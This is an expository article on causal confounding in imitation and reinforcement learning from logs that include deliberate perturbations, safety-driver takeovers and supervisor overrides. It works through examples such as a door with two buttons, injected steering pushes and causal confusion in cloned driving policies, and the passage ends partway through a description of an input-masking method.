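# Causal confounding in data from deliberate perturbations and supervisor interventions

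## What a log can tell a learner about actions

Causal confounding is a distortion in data that occurs when whatever led someone to take an action also affected what happened next. If doctors give the strongest drug only to the sickest patients, the hospital's records can make that drug look harmful even when it helps. The same problem arises in machine learning whenever a program learns how to act from a log, which is a record of what a system observed, what it did and what happened next.

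Logs from robots, vehicles, software agents and clinics often include deliberate interference. An engineer may add a perturbation, a disturbance to an action or a state, to test how the system copes. A safety driver may perform a takeover, taking control of the running system for a few steps because a crash looked close. A supervisor or an automatic filter may override a single action and substitute another. These stretches of data are valuable because they show boundary states, states close to failure or to some limit, which ordinary operation rarely reaches. But a learner can also easily get cause and effect wrong in them. The size of the error depends on who or what chose the logged action, what information that person or program had at the time, and whether the log contains that information.

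A learner can use a log in two ways. It can copy the recorded behaviour to produce a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning (fitting a program to examples with known answers). Each example is a recorded observation, and the answer is the action the demonstrator took. The learner can instead use the log to predict what each action would lead to, and choose the action with the best predicted outcome.

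Both uses suffer from covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a policy was trained on and those it receives when it acts. For example, a policy cloned from a careful driver drifts slightly to one side and views the lane from an angle that is rare in the driver's data, so it has few examples to go by. More examples from that angle would help. Confounding is a separate problem, in which a common cause of two variables makes them correlate beyond any effect of one on the other. It can mislead a learner even about situations that the log covers thousands of times, and more data of the same sort would make the learner's estimate more precise without correcting it.

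### A door, a light and two buttons

Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, explain confounding with a toy case small enough to work by hand. A door has a light and two buttons. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. On red, button A opens the door; on green, button B does. A person who can see the light presses buttons for a while, not very carefully: A on 90% of reds, and B on only 60% of greens. The log keeps the button and whether the door opened, and leaves out the light. Over 100 typical presses, the full story looks like this:

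| Light | Presses of A | Presses of B |
|---|---|---|
| Red (60) | 54, door opens | 6, door stays shut |
| Green (40) | 16, door stays shut | 24, door opens |

Someone who has only the log knows the column totals. A was pressed 70 times and worked 54 times, so P(open | A) is 0.77. B was pressed 30 times and worked 24 times, so P(open | B) is 0.80, which makes B look slightly better. Suppose a colour-blind person uses these figures to choose a button. The light will be red 60% of the time whichever button they press, so A will work for them 60% of the time and B 40%. The percentages from the log are too high for both buttons and rank them in the wrong order.

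The light is the confounder here because it influenced which button the person pressed and also determined whether the press would work. In the log, a press on B is good evidence that the light was green (24 times in 30). But the colour-blind visitor's own press on B is not evidence of the light's colour, since the visitor can't tell which colour it is.

Cloning does badly too. The sighted person opened the door 78% of the time. A clone that never sees the light can only match how often that person pressed A, which was 70% of the time, so it opens the door 54% of the time (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40). Always pressing A would open it 60% of the time. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) give a similar example in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. A learner who copies how often a physician prescribes each treatment, without knowing what the physician knew about the patients, gets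 a lower recovery rate.

Causal inference has a notation for the difference. P(open | B) is the chance that the door opened on occasions when somebody happened to press B. P(open | do(B)) is the chance that it opens if someone sets the button to B from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In causal inference, this kind of setting is called an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the symbol do(), known as the do-operator. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. A working gauge shows the pressure in the boiler, but if someone breaks the gauge and forces it to zero, the pressure doesn't change. For the door, P(open | B) is 0.80 and P(open | do(B)) is 0.40.

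### What the log leaves open, and how to close it

Even a cleverer learner could not have detected the confounding from the log alone. Suppose a second door has a light that is only decorative. Its button A works on a random 77% of presses and its button B on a random 80%, and the person in front of it presses A 70% of the time, also at random. This door produces the same two-column log as the first, but here the log is a good guide to which button works better, and a newcomer should press B. More generally, Lattimore and Ong (2018) state in *A Primer on Causal Analysis* that there is no test for confounding in observational data.

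Bareinboim and colleagues prove a version of this for sequential problems, in which each action changes the state the next action faces. For any environment of the standard form they study, there is another with the same state changes and average rewards in a passive record but different ones once the learner acts. Checking that such data satisfy the Markov property, as engineers often do, does not help. The property means that the present state and action contain everything from the past that bears on what comes next, and it can hold in both the passive record and the record of the learner's own actions.

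The door log still gives a range for how often each button would work if it were always pressed. Of the 100 presses in the log, 54 were presses of A that worked. On the 30 occasions when the person pressed B, A might have worked every time or never, so the true rate for A lies between 54% and 84%. The same calculation puts B between 24% and 94%. Gasse and colleagues derive these bounds from a general theorem. The bounds rule out some rates, but the two ranges overlap far too much to show which button is better.

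The repair is easy if the person reports the colour before each press and the log includes it. Split the log by colour, find how often each button worked within each colour, then average over the colours at their natural frequencies:

P(open | do(button)) = Σ over light of P(light) × P(open | light, button)

For A this comes to 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60, and for B to 0.60 × 0 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.40. This calculation is the adjustment formula, and it works however badly the person chose the buttons. Lattimore and Ong apply it to preschool, where richer parents are more likely to enrol their children, and those children are more likely to finish high school even without preschool. Comparing graduation rates within each income group, and then weighting the groups by their share of the population, removes the bias from income. The result is still biased if the list of confounders is incomplete, for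 example if something besides income influenced both enrolment and graduation.

An equivalent method weights each row by one over the probability of its action. The 54 successful presses of A on red count as 54 / 0.9 = 60, and the 16 failures on green count as 16 / 0.4 = 40, which again gives A a success rate of 60 in 100. The method needs positivity, the condition that every action has some chance of occurring in every relevant situation, because a probability of zero would mean dividing by zero.

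The physician in Bareinboim and colleagues' example violates this condition. He gives one treatment to the oldest fifth of his patients and another to everyone else. The oldest patients don't recover on either treatment, so the log shows a recovery rate of zero for a treatment that would help more people than the other if everyone received it. Adding age to the log would not fix the comparison, because no younger patient received the treatment he reserved for the oldest.

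### Deleting a factor

The adjustment formula follows from a more general rule about joint probabilities. The probability of a particular colour, button and result splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

P(light, button, door) = P(light) × P(button | light) × P(door | light, button)

The middle factor describes the habits of whoever is pressing. If someone sets the button to A from outside, those habits stop mattering, and the factor goes:

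P(light, door | do(A)) = P(light) × P(door | light, A)

Summing over the two colours recovers the adjustment formula. The rule used here, truncated factorisation, drops the factors of the variables that someone has set and keeps the rest. Kaddour and colleagues explain it with a lawn sprinkler. The season affects both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs, and the rain and sprinkler together make the pavement slippery. Once somebody turns the sprinkler on by hand, the season no longer affects the sprinkler, but it still affects the rain.

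Ordinary conditioning, by contrast, skews the mix of lights, and this skew causes all of the error. Restricting the door log to presses of A leaves 54 red lights and 16 green ones, whereas the natural mix is 60 to 40.

Truncated factorisation assumes that interfering with one variable leaves the other factors unchanged. Lattimore and Ong report the objection that real interventions affect many variables at once, in ways that no single do() can express. They reply that the analyst can add variables to describe how the interference works. That seems right in principle, but it is demanding for whoever keeps the log, who must notice, for example, if a shove meant to disturb a robot's arm also knocks its camera out of line.

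### Why a regime label matters

Lattimore and Ong call data observational when the learner did not control the action. Gasse and colleagues use a definition based on information, which is more useful for logs. They call data observational when the process that chose the actions may have used information missing from the log, and interventional when the actions were random or followed a rule that used only information in the log. By this definition, a log of some other colour-blind person at the door is interventional, even though the learner did not control the actions. So is a recording of a person playing an Atari game, since the player has only the picture and the sound to go on. A robot's training data may well be observational. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes demonstrations from agents with privileged sensors, whose readings the learner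 will not have.

Pooling both kinds of data in one file can mislead a learner. Suppose the file contains the sighted person's 100 presses and another 100 from someone who presses at random. The random presser hits A 50 times and succeeds on 30, and hits B 50 times and succeeds on 20, so that half of the file gives the true rates of 0.60 and 0.40. In the pooled file, A has worked on 84 of 120 presses and B on 44 of 80, or 0.70 and 0.55. These rates match neither the sighted person's success rates nor those a colour-blind visitor should expect. A still correctly ranks above B in this mixture, but the order would reverse if the sighted person supplied 95% of the presses. A lopsided mixture is more likely in practice, because Lattimore and Ong note that experimental datasets are often much smaller than observational ones.

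The solution is a regime label, a field in the log that identifies who or what chose each action. With it, a learner can use the random rows alone or fit one model that treats the two kinds of row differently, as the method of Gasse and colleagues does. The sighted person's rows are still confounded, but the label keeps the learner from treating them as random.

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), the statistician Philip Dawid sets out an approach to causality built around such a label. The label takes one value for each treatment that somebody might impose, and another for the natural course of events. Applying a finding from the natural regime to an imposed one then requires an explicit assumption that the relevant distribution is the same in both. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) applies the idea to series of decisions, and treats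 every statement of probability as depending on some regime, even if the writer doesn't mention it. Ignoring the regime can produce figures like the pooled 0.70, which is not the probability under any regime of interest.

### Perturbed logs that pass for passive ones

Deliberate interference can change the regime mid-run, sometimes for a fraction of a second. A learner that treats the log as a passive record can draw wrong conclusions about the actions, states or outcomes. The cases below are illustrative and use invented numbers unless a source is named.

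Suppose a driver holds the wheel straight on a straight, empty road while a program turns it ten degrees to the left on one step in ten. If the log stores the executed action (what the car carried out) and not the proposed action (what the driver chose), a tenth of the examples pair an empty road with a left turn, and the learner treats the program's actions as the driver's choices. A clone that samples from the learned distribution will jerk the wheel left about as often as the program did. A clone that predicts the average will steer steadily left by one degree. In terms of the factorisation, the program replaced P(action | observation) on some steps, and the learner has fitted a mixture of the old factor and the new one.

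Forced states cause a different mistake, in which the learner takes the staged frequency of a situation for its natural one. A team wants data on a robot arm near the edge of a table, so it starts 200 of 1,000 runs with a cup half over the edge. Ordinary work would put the cup there 5 times in 1,000. Anyone who reads the log as a sample of normal operation will think such cups are forty times as common as they are, and will estimate far too high an accident rate. A policy that weighs speed against caution may then favor caution far too much. The staging does not distort what happens to a cup once it is on the edge, provided that the staged cups resemble the ones that get there by themselves.

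A learner can also confuse the reason for an intervention with its effect. Gasse and colleagues describe human drivers who brake when they see someone waiting to cross. The car's camera has a narrower view and captures the pedestrian only once they walk in front of the car, so the braking comes before the pedestrian in the log. A naive learner trained to avoid hitting people could infer that braking makes pedestrians appear, and that it should never brake.

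A learner can draw the same wrong inference from takeovers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 stretches of road are dangerous, and a safety driver takes over on 90 of those and on 9 of the 900 safe ones. Dangerous stretches end in a crash half the time without a takeover and a fifth of the time with one. Safe stretches never do. The log will contain 18 crashes in 99 takeovers, or 18%, and 5 crashes in the 901 other stretches, or about 0.6%. The crash rate is about thirty times as high with takeovers as without, yet the driver is preventing crashes. The rate across all stretches would be 2% if she always took over and 5% if she never did.

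### Why a takeover is not a randomised experiment

Takeover data may still need adjustment for confounding, even though a takeover is an intervention on the robot's policy. The supervisor sets the action from outside, so her judgement replaces the factor for the robot's own choice. Unlike the coin flip in a randomised experiment, her judgement depends on things she saw that the log may lack.

Suppose a supervisor sometimes grabs the wheel and swerves left, and nearly always avoids a collision by doing so. She checks the mirror first and brakes instead if the left lane is occupied, so her swerve is evidence that the lane is clear. A car that can't see the left lane has no such evidence when it swerves. If it learned from a log of her interventions that swerving left ends well, it would swerve into occupied lanes.

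Lattimore and Ong describe a medical counterpart. A trial assigns a drug by coin toss, so no trait of the patients can influence the assignment. Some patients then fail to take what the coin gave them. If their reasons have to do with their health, confounding returns for the effect of taking the drug. The effect of prescribing it stays clean, since the coin still decided that. (The coin can also serve as an instrument, a variable that moves the input but is unrelated to the hidden cause that distorts the outcome.)

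The same distinction applies when a robot proposes random exploratory actions and a supervisor blocks the alarming ones. A learner can use the log to estimate, without bias, the effect of proposing an action with that supervisor present. It cannot estimate the effect of executing the action in the same way, and that effect is what matters for a robot that will later run unsupervised.

An automatic filter can avoid hidden confounding if its rule uses only quantities in the log, but it can still violate positivity. If a filter overrides the robot whenever it comes within half a metre of a wall, and never otherwise, the log contains no free actions within that distance and no overrides beyond it. However often the robot comes within 40 centimetres of a wall, the log contains no case of what happens there without the filter. Disabling the filter occasionally at random would supply such cases,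 but each time the robot could hit the wall.

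## Pushing a car or robot off course to record recoveries

Good drivers seldom come close to leaving the road, so a policy cloned from their driving is trained on few examples of how to get back once it drifts. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) credits Dean Pomerleau with an early observation of this problem. His 1989 ALVINN system, a small neural network that steered a car, would head for the edge of the road and then fail to recover.

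Designers therefore cause such errors on purpose, with a competent driver or program ready to correct them. This produces many boundary states, but each disturbance also adds a movement to the log that the demonstrator didn't choose. Whether a clone learns the recovery or the disturbance depends on which action the log pairs with each observation.

### Moving the picture instead of the car

The safest method leaves the car in its lane and shifts the camera's view. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues used it to train a steering network at NVIDIA in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Their car carried three cameras. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, the outer two recorded what the central one would have seen if the car had been further left or right. Software produced other shifts, and all rotations, by warping the nearest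 camera's picture. The team drew the size of each disturbance from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation it had measured in human drivers.

The driver's real steering angle would be the wrong label for a shifted picture, because she chose it from a different position. Bojarski and colleagues replaced it with an angle that would return the car to the desired position and direction in two seconds. The shifts were random, so they had no common cause with anything else in the log. But the correction came from geometry and could differ from what a driver near the kerb would do, since she might wait for a cyclist to pass before steering back.

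The warping also treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees. Bojarski and colleagues report that this caused no major problems in training. But a network could in principle use the distortion to tell how far the software had shifted an image, and the distortion would be absent on a real road.

Trained on about 72 hours of recorded driving, the network steered for roughly 98% of a typical trip in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also steered for ten miles on a multi-lane highway without the driver stepping in. Bojarski and colleagues report no comparison with a network trained without the shifted pictures, so these figures don't show how much the shifts contributed.

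*ChauffeurNet* (2018) does make that comparison. Its driving network plans from a top-down drawing of the road and traffic, so its designers could move the car without warping a camera image. They took a recorded stretch of expert driving, displaced the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the original start, the displaced midpoint and the original end, and used the part leading back to the original route as the label.

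The designers tested recovery in 20 simulated runs that began off-centre on the approach to a curve. A plain clone recovered in none of them. Adding displaced examples to the training data was enough for recovery in the ten runs with lower starting speeds. Two versions recovered in all 20, but their training also penalised collisions and leaving the road, and put less emphasis on imitation. Displaced examples helped less with other skills. A model trained with them but without the penalties still hit a parked car about half the time.

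On ordinary recordings, the plain clone nevertheless predicted the expert's path more accurately than the best-driving model did. A test set of good driving lacks examples of recovery, just as the training set does, so it can't show whether a policy has learned to recover.

### Pushing the wheel

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, first used a three-camera setup like NVIDIA's and found the resulting policies too fragile. So for part of the data collection, a program added a slowly rising and falling signal to the driver's steering command, which made the car drift until the driver steered back. In one example, the drift lasts about a second and the correction another second and a half. The car executed the sum of the two signals, but the training label was only the driver's signal.

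Codevilla and colleagues used two hours of simulated driving, of which only about 12 minutes contained such pushes. They compared networks trained with and without driving that included pushes, both in a simulator and on a one-fifth-scale truck. The networks also received commands such as "turn left at the next intersection".

| Test | With pushes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed, training town (simulator) | 88% | 56% |
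| Trips completed, new town (simulator) | 64% | 22% |
| Intersections missed (truck) | 0% | 24.4% |
| Human interventions per run (truck) | 0.67 | 8.67 |

Each truck figure is an average of only three runs, but the differences are large and all in the same direction. Strong pushes were "quite exhausting" for the driver.

It would help to know how strong the pushes need to be. Laskey and colleagues argue that they should resemble the errors the trained robot will make, which nobody knows until the robot has been trained. Their algorithm, DART, approaches the answer in rounds. A supervisor gives some demonstrations, and the robot trains a provisional policy on them. The algorithm then compares the two at the recorded states. For a single steering command, the estimated noise variance is

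average of (robot's command − supervisor's command)²

and DART scales this up or down to match a guess at the robot's final error. The supervisor gives the next demonstrations with noise of that size added to her commands. The labels are the commands she intended.

Laskey and colleagues also derive a bound that shows why noise could help. Take a measure of disagreement between robot and supervisor that lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and add it up over T steps. The expected total on the robot's own runs differs from the total on the noisy demonstrations by at most

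T × √(½ × KL)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the noisy demonstrations cover what the robot does. Without noise, a supervisor who always acts the same way in the same state has zero probability of doing anything else. The divergence is then infinite as soon as the robot errs. Gaussian noise gives every command some probability and makes the divergence finite, much as positivity prevents division by zero in the adjustment methods. A finite bound can still be too loose to promise much, and the proof assumes that the noise doesn't change how the supervisor acts. Laskey and colleagues concede that this may not hold for people.

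In one test of DART, a Toyota robot had to push groceries aside to reach a mustard bottle. Four people supervised it, each giving 40 demonstrations per method. Policies trained with DART succeeded 79% of the time, against 49% for ordinary cloning. Doubling the target noise level reduced DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because the supervisors found the extra noise hard to cope with. In simulated walking tasks, DART matched DAgger, in which the supervisor labels states the robot reaches by itself. Untuned noise did poorly in those tasks.

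These comparisons show that recovery data is useful, but they don't test the choice of label, because Codevilla and colleagues and Laskey and colleagues all trained on the demonstrator's intended command. A small calculation shows what could have gone wrong if they hadn't.

### Cloning the wrong column

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Let x(t) be a car's offset from the lane centre at step t, with positive values to the right. The next offset is the present offset plus the executed steering:

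x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The driver wants to remove half of the offset at each step, so her own command is −0.5 x(t). A program adds a push d(t), and the car executes the sum:

u(t) = −0.5 x(t) + d(t)

Each push has a fresh random part and a part left over from the step before:

d(t) = e(t) + e(t−1)

The e terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A push to the right is therefore likely to follow another push to the right, as in a gust of wind that lasts for two steps. Putting the equations together gives

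x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + d(t)

The present push is e(t) + e(t−1). The present offset already includes the previous push, e(t−1) + e(t−2), and the older parts of the offset come from e(t−2) and before. The present push and the offset therefore share only e(t−1), and their covariance is 1.

Now let V be the variance of the offset once the car has been driving for a while, so that V is the same at every step. The variance of a push is 2. Taking the variance of both sides of the last equation gives

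V = 0.25 V + 2 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 V + 3

and so V = 4.

A clone that predicts the executed steering from the offset, by least squares, learns a gain equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the offset:

(−0.5 × 4 + 1) / 4 = −0.25

A clone trained on the driver's own command learns −0.5, because that command is −0.5 times the offset every time.

The confounder is e(t−1). It helped move the car to the right and still pushes it right while the driver steers left, so the executed steering looks like a weak response to the offset. A clone with a gain of −0.25 removes a quarter of the offset per step. After four undisturbed steps, it still has 32% of its original offset, compared with 6% for the driver. Under the same pushes as before, the variance of the clone's offset would be 8, twice the driver's.

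If each push is independent of the last, the offset and the present push are uncorrelated and the bias disappears. If each push instead tends to reverse the last one, so that d(t) = e(t) − e(t−1), the bias changes direction and the clone overcorrects.

| Pushes | Gain from executed steering | Gain from driver's command |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to continue | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Independent | −0.5 | −0.5 |
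| Tend to reverse | −1.25 | −0.5 |

DART belongs in the middle row. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) describes DART's noise as a Gaussian draw added to the expert's action at each step, and Codevilla and colleagues also describe it as independent over time. Cloning the executed command would then add noise to the labels without biasing the average response. Codevilla and colleagues chose lasting pushes because they wanted the car to drift gradually, and the choice of label matters most with pushes of this kind.

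Keeping the driver's command solves the problem here because she responds only to the offset. Suppose instead that she feels each push through the wheel and immediately cancels half of it. Her command is now −0.5 x(t) − 0.5 d(t), and a clone given only the offset learns a gain of −0.75. Recording the push would let the learner separate her two responses. Without that record, the learner can neither do this nor subtract the push from the executed steering, so it needs other methods.

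### The same pushes reveal what steering does

A learner that wants to predict the effect of steering needs the pushes. Suppose it doesn't know how the car moves and fits the equation

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t)

The true values are a = 1 and b = 1. If the driver works undisturbed, the steering is always −0.5 times the offset. Substituting that in gives

x(t+1) = (a − 0.5 b) x(t)

In the log, the offset halves at each step, so the learner can work out only that a − 0.5 b = 0.5. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.5 and b = 0, which describe a car that returns to the centre by itself and does not respond to steering. No amount of undisturbed driving by this driver could rule out those values.

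A recorded push lets the learner work out both a and b. Suppose the offset is 2 on two occasions. Without a push, the driver steers −1 and the next offset is 1. With a push of +1, the executed steering is 0 and the next offset is 2. Increasing the steering by 1 increased the next offset by 1, so b = 1. With zero steering the offset stayed at 2, so a = 1. Unlike do(), the push leaves the driver's habits in place. It adds a part to the steering that her habits don't determine, and the learner can measure the effect of that part.

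Control engineers call this closed-loop identification, which means estimating how a system responds while a controller is reacting to it. They call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough for the estimate to succeed. Laskey and colleagues cite this condition, and the practice of meeting it by adding random noise to the control signal, as precedents for DART.

The two uses of the log need different steering columns. A model of the car must take the executed steering as its input, because that is what moved the car. The driver's command can't replace it, since the command is a fixed multiple of the offset with or without the pushes. The clone needs the driver's command as its label. A log with only one of these columns and no record of the pushes is adequate for only one of the two uses.

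Correlated pushes don't harm the model of the car in this example, because nothing else disturbs the car. Real wind can last for many steps and affect both the offset and where the car goes next, which would distort a simple fit. If a program generates the pushes independently of the wind, the learner can still use them as an instrument.

### Sensors that move with the push

The source of a push can also affect other readings in the log. For example, if the motor that pushes the steering wheel hums and a microphone picks up the hum, the sound will vary with the steering even though turning the wheel doesn't cause it. A learner that uses the log to identify which readings it can control may well include the microphone's by mistake.

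Liu, Cheng and Bogdan set up a version of this in three simulated control tasks in *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026). They added 12 readings that no action could influence and a hidden signal that changed gradually. The signal could disturb the actions, drive the 12 extra readings, do both or do neither. Each method had to identify the readings that the actions affected. The scores below combine the share of a method's choices that were correct with the share of correct readings it found, and 1 is perfect.

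| Method | No hidden influence | Actions only | Readings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.919 | 0.724 | 0.919 | 0.403 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.733 |
| Interventional Boundary Discovery | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.949 |

Mutual information ranks readings by their statistical association with the actions. Inverse dynamics trains a network to infer the action from earlier and later readings, then keeps the readings most useful for that inference. Both methods use the existing log. Liu and colleagues' Interventional Boundary Discovery collects 80 runs with its usual exploratory actions and 80 with actions drawn uniformly at random. It measures each reading's average size of change over 1, 5 and 10 steps, and keeps the reading if the two sets of runs differ by more than chance would explain. The random actions do not depend on the hidden signal,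 so the signal can no longer link the actions to the extra readings.

When the signal affected both, mutual information selected an average of 8.5 of the 12 false readings. Its score fell to 0.724 even when the signal disturbed only the actions, which creates no common cause, so confounding accounts for just the further drop to 0.403.

The new method needs about 32,000 steps of probing, half of them with random actions. Liu and colleagues note that replacing actions is natural in simulation but requires a safe procedure on real hardware. Uniformly random steering can't be used safely in traffic. In theory, the actions can be drawn from any distribution that doesn't depend on the hidden signal, but gentler actions would have smaller effects, which would take more runs to detect.

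### Injected errors in recent robot training

Robot projects in 2026 still separate the disturbance from the response. *ARSTAG* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2026) turns one photograph and a written instruction into simulated training data for a robot arm. It disturbs some demonstrations by displacing the arm as it approaches an object, or by shifting and tilting the planned grip so that the arm misses. A scripted expert with access to the simulator's exact state then replans and finishes the task. ARSTAG leaves the disturbance out of the training data and records only what the expert does afterwards.

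ARSTAG treats delays similarly. Real robots carry out commands late, so the simulator waits two to eight steps before executing each one, while the log records the expert's command without the delay. As with Codevilla and colleagues' driver, the learner copies the proposed action, but what it observes next results from the executed one.

The system also discards failed recoveries. This makes sense for cloning, because the robot should not copy failures. But a learner that used the same data to judge which situations are dangerous would see only successful recoveries from displaced arms and missed grips. The best policy trained on ARSTAG's data succeeded in 74.6% of attempts on a real robot, averaged over seven tasks. That figure measures the whole system and does not isolate the value of the recoveries.

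ARSTAG needs an expert present to respond to each disturbance. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) try to remove that requirement with PARS, a method that adds random errors to the robot's recorded joint and gripper readings in existing demonstrations. As with NVIDIA's shifted pictures, it is not obvious what the label should be, because nobody demonstrated a movement from the altered position.

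When the arm's readings are altered, common practice is to keep the original movement as the label for every step the policy predicts. That label was correct for where the arm really was. If it specifies positions, it trains the policy to make the displaced arm jump back at once, and if it specifies changes in position, the arm repeats the original movement from the wrong place and never returns. PARS has the policy predict 20 steps and, for examples with altered readings, compares only the last ten with the demonstration. The first ten have no label, so the policy can find its own way back. Unaltered examples still train all 20 steps.

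Park and Lee tested PARS with six kinds of policy on 51 simulated tasks. Average success rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for all six. One transformer-based policy went from 57.4% to 67.7%, while the common practice raised it only to 59.3%. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because Park and Lee report the best PARS setting for each task, and with 50 attempts per success rate, a setting can come out best partly by luck. They also measured where the policies were heading after an error. In four of the six, the predicted path ended closer to the demonstrated positions than it began. The two diffusion-based policies still moved away, but less than before.

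An artificial error in a joint reading is mild because it leaves the objects in the scene where they were, whereas a real fumble might knock over the bowl the robot was meant to pick up. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 failures that robot models had produced by themselves in simulation, and tested whether models could complete the task from there. The models rarely succeeded when the robot first had to put an object right or clear an obstruction. Human operators then recorded 3,184 recoveries for training. Training on these raised one model's success rate after a failure from 5.7% to 11.6% on one group of tasks, but only from 26.0% to 26.2% on another. Scores on the ordinary tasks changed by up to three points, some up and some down. Since even human demonstrations of recovery from real failures brought only modest gains here, there is reason to be cautious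 about how far recoveries from milder, artificial errors will carry over.

### How much weight to give boundary states

Recovery data exaggerates how often things go wrong. This does limited harm to a cloned policy, which needs to learn the right action for each observation, because extra examples from the edge of the lane don't change the right action in the middle. But if the policy is too simple to fit both, how well it fits each depends on the proportion of examples.

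Suppose a driver removes half of a 10 cm offset in one step but all of a 30 cm offset. A clone can learn only one gain, and a tenth of its examples come from 30 cm, with the rest from 10 cm. Least squares gives large offsets more influence, so the clone's gain is −0.75, halfway between the driver's two responses. It oversteers at 10 cm, the offset typical of ordinary driving, and understeers at 30 cm. Giving each 30 cm example a tenth of the normal weight changes the gain to about −0.55. The clone then steers much like the driver at 10 cm, but it corrects only 16 cm of a 30 cm offset.

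*ChauffeurNet* gives displaced examples a tenth of the weight of real ones "to avoid learning a propensity for perturbed driving". Its input includes the car's past positions, which in a displaced example contain a swerve that no driver made, and this is a reason for caution regardless of how common such examples are. The published comparisons don't vary the weight, so they provide no evidence that one-tenth is better than one-half or one-hundredth.

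Estimates of risk do need the natural frequencies. In the earlier example of cups staged on the edge of a table, each of the 200 staged runs should get a weight of 1/40, and each of the other 800 a weight of about 1.24. Calculating these weights requires a regime label for each run and an estimate of the natural frequency from a different source.

Applying the same weights to a cloning dataset would largely defeat the purpose of staging the cups, because examples from the edge would again have almost no influence. The more relevant frequencies for a clone are those it will encounter when it acts on its own, which DART tries to match through the size of its noise. These frequencies depend on the clone's own errors, so a weight that suits an error-prone early version may be too heavy for a later one that seldom gets near the edge.

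## Imitators that mistake an effect of braking for its cause

An imitator can learn the wrong cause of an action even from undisturbed driving, because each action affects the next observation. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two networks of the same design learn from the same recordings, but one receives the whole camera image and the other an image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the network trained with the dashboard covered brakes for pedestrians, but the other brakes only when the light is already on.

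This failure, called causal confusion, happens when the policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. The telltale sign is that the policy drives worse when given more information.

This example, with invented numbers, shows why a clone would prefer the light. In 1,000 steps of driving, ten pedestrians cross the road at different times, each for 20 steps, and the driver brakes exactly while one is crossing. The light shows whether the car was braking one step earlier.

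| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, driver brakes | 190 | 10 |
| No pedestrian, driver doesn't brake | 10 | 790 |

Suppose the clone reads the light perfectly but correctly detects whether a pedestrian is there on only 90% of steps, with random errors. Copying the light gives the right action on 980 steps, and relying on the detector gives it on 900. Even a clone that combines the two inputs optimally will copy the light every time. For example, when the light is off and the detector reports a pedestrian, the report is right 9 times and wrong 79 times.

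When the clone drives, the light shows its own braking instead of the driver's. The clone starts with the light off, so it doesn't brake, and the light stays off. As a result, it brakes for none of the ten pedestrians and now takes the right action on only 800 steps, compared with 900 for a clone that couldn't see the light.

### Adding the previous action to simulated tasks

In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the previous state and action influence everything in the present observation. Some of what the driver observes, such as the pedestrian, causes her next action. The light does not, but it still correlates with that action, because the previous state and action affect the light directly and affect her next action through the pedestrian. The previous state and action are therefore a confounder in this graph. If somebody switched the light on and off by hand, the driver would ignore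 it, which would show that it doesn't cause her actions.

To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues cloned programs that had already learned five tasks. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, which uses a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Some clones received the previous action as an extra input. In the games, this was a small number in the corner of the picture. Others received random noise in its place, or the ordinary picture.

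All the clones predicted the experts' actions almost perfectly on demonstrations kept out of training. Clones that weren't shown the previous action came close to the experts' scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that were shown it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clones shown the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the others but played worse.

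The paper also reproduces results from Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained models to imitate driving in the video game GTA V, with and without the car's past positions as input. Lower perplexity means better prediction of held-out driving.

| Input | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

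The collision counts have wide error margins, but the policy that predicted less well did better on all three driving measures. The training data already included perturbations of the expert's driving, so some recovery data was not enough to prevent the problem. Removing past positions to stop the copying also removes useful information, such as the car's speed.

### Searching for the right inputs

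A common statistical test fails to identify the misleading inputs. It checks whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the misleading input, the previous action, carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the misleading input scored slightly higher than the true causes. The test fails because the previous state and action completely determine the car's present position and speed, so these add no further information.

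De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to act under every possible choice of inputs, then try the choices out. With n inputs, a mask G is a list of n ones and zeros that says which inputs to keep. For each training example, the program draws a mask at random, sets the dropped inputs to zero, and gives the network the result together with the mask:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

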